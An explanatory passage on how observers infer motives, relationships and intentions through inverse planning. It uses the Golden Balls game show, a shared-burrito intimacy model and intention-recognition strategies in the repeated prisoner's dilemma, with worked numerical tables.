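People may also be generous because others are watching. In the final of the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Splitting never earns a player more money than stealing, but the players have usually promised to split, and the audience will see whether they keep their word.

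Suppose Arthur and Bella are playing for a $100,000 pot, and Arthur chooses to split. He might dislike unequal results, or he might want to look good on television. Knowing what he expected Bella to do can help distinguish these motives.

In the table, the first Arthur loses the equivalent of 70 cents for every dollar he is ahead and 20 cents for every dollar he is behind. The second cares only about money and his reputation, and being seen to split is worth $30,000 to him. The table gives values in thousands of dollars.

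| Arthur's estimate that Bella will split | Dislikes inequality: split / steal | Wants a good reputation: split / steal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | **36** / 24 | 70 / **80** |
| 40% | 8 / **12** | **50** / 40 |

Dislike of inequality makes Arthur split if he trusts Bella, because he doesn't want to take her half, and steal if he distrusts her, because he doesn't want to end up behind. Concern for his reputation makes him more likely to split when he distrusts her, since keeping his word costs him less when he expects little money anyway. An observer who knew that Arthur distrusted Bella could therefore take his decision to split as evidence that he cares about his reputation. A more direct test would be to see what he does when he thinks nobody is watching.

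In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied how observers reason about such players. Participants predicted how strongly a player would feel each of 20 emotions, such as joy, guilt and envy, after a given result. The researchers' model first uses inverse planning to infer from the player's choice how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation, and what they expected the other player to do. It then compares the result with those preferences and expectations.

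A version of the model based only on money could not explain the participants' predictions. Fairness or reputation contributed to nearly every emotion. For example, participants expected a player who split and was cheated to feel contempt as well as disappointment.

The study shows which motives observers attribute to players, but Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether those attributions were correct. In principle, an observer could use a player's reaction as a second clue to the motive, but a player who cares about reputation has a reason to hide disappointment on television.

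### What an action reveals about a relationship

A generous or friendly act can also depend on how close two people are. If two people bite from the same burrito, most observers would guess that they are close friends or a couple. Standard inverse planning would infer only that they both wanted the burrito.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added a social cost to the calculation. They treat the pair as a single decision-maker who weighs the reward of an action against its effort and the discomfort it causes:

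$$\text{discomfort}=\text{risk}\times(1-I)^{c}$$

Risk measures how much the action exposes the two people to each other, for example through shared saliva. $I$ is their intimacy, from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and $c$ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort.

Suppose the pair are equally likely to be close friends ($I=0.9$) or colleagues ($I=0.1$), and $c$ is 1. They can bite from the same burrito (a risk of 4), fetch a knife to divide it (no risk), or walk away. The burrito is worth 3, or 5 if they are very hungry. Fetching the knife takes 1 unit of effort if it is near and 3 if it is far. The softmax rule then gives these probabilities.

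| Situation | Close friends bite | Colleagues bite | Posterior for close friends after they bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife near | 62% | 6% | 91% |
| Knife far | 87% | 22% | 80% |
| Knife far, very hungry | 92% | 33% | 74% |

Sharing the burrito is weaker evidence of friendship when hunger or the lack of a knife could also explain it.

In six experiments with 1,554 participants in total, people reasoned in much the same way about short stories. They inferred less intimacy from risky sharing when the pair badly wanted the food or when a safer way to share took more effort. When they already knew the relationship, they instead inferred how much the pair wanted the food. They took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the two were colleagues, and declining to share as stronger evidence of a lack of desire when they were close friends.

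The model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at about 0.99. A version of the model that left out discomfort could not infer relationships, and one that treated risky sharing as a direct sign of intimacy could not account for hunger or effort. The results were similar for other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a bed or revealing a secret. Weights fitted to the food stories alone predicted judgements about these new stories almost as well as weights fitted to the new stories themselves.

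The model's interpretation of each story depends on what else the pair could have done. A language model generates these alternatives and rates their reward, effort and risk, so researchers don't have to list them by hand.

Intimacy differs from altruism in this model. Colleagues may care a great deal about each other's success and still not want to share a fork. But because the model treats the pair as one decision-maker, it cannot represent disagreement between them, such as one person sharing food reluctantly. An observer who used it could mistake pressure for closeness. The food stories were set in the United States, and the experiments tested agreement with other readers, not accuracy about real couples.

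### Recognising intentions in repeated games

In a repeated game, recognising the other player's intentions can affect how much a player earns. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

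Two well-known strategies use a fixed rule to respond to the previous round. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good result (3 or 5 points) and changes it after a bad one. Han and Pereira's *Intention-based Decision Making for Strategic Scenarios Dynamics via Computational Logic* describes two strategies that instead try to recognise the other player's intention.

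The first counts how often the other player cooperated and defected in recent rounds, and estimates whether they intend to cooperate next. It also accounts for trust, because a player may defect after losing confidence in their partner. It cooperates if the other player seems likely to, and otherwise defects.

Judging a partner by several rounds helps when people make mistakes. Suppose a partner has cooperated in four of the last five rounds but defected in the latest one. Tit-for-tat would retaliate. If someone who intends to cooperate does so 90% of the time, and someone who intends to defect cooperates only 10% of the time, this record is 729 times as likely to come from the first kind of partner. A player who recognises this will keep cooperating.

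The second strategy tries to recognise which rule the other player is following. This is impossible while everyone cooperates, because tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves. The rules can be told apart by how they respond to one defection followed by a return to cooperation.

| Partner's rule | When you defect | Next round, when you cooperate | Round after that |
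|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

A player who tests tit-for-tat by defecting once loses only 1 point, getting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. An observer who wasn't testing anyone could learn the same thing from an accidental defection.

Han and Pereira's second strategy infers which rule the other player is following. When its confidence is at least 70%, it cooperates with tit-for-tat players and defects against players who always defect. It cooperates with win-stay-lose-shift players only when they are about to cooperate. It also defects against players who always cooperate, which gives it 5 points a round instead of 3 and leaves the other player with none. When its confidence is below 70%, it can opt out of the round.

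In simulations published by Han, Pereira and Francisco Santos in 2011 and 2012, these strategies did better than tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift in changing populations of players. The second strategy shows that a player who correctly infers someone's intentions can use that knowledge to exploit them as well as to cooperate.

In 2025, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed the Bayesian Reciprocator, a simulated player that infers other players' preferences and values their payoffs only to the extent that it estimates they reciprocate. It therefore has a reason to keep cooperating with a generous partner it could exploit. Because it infers players' preferences instead of copying their moves, it can also use what it learned about someone in one game when playing with them in another.
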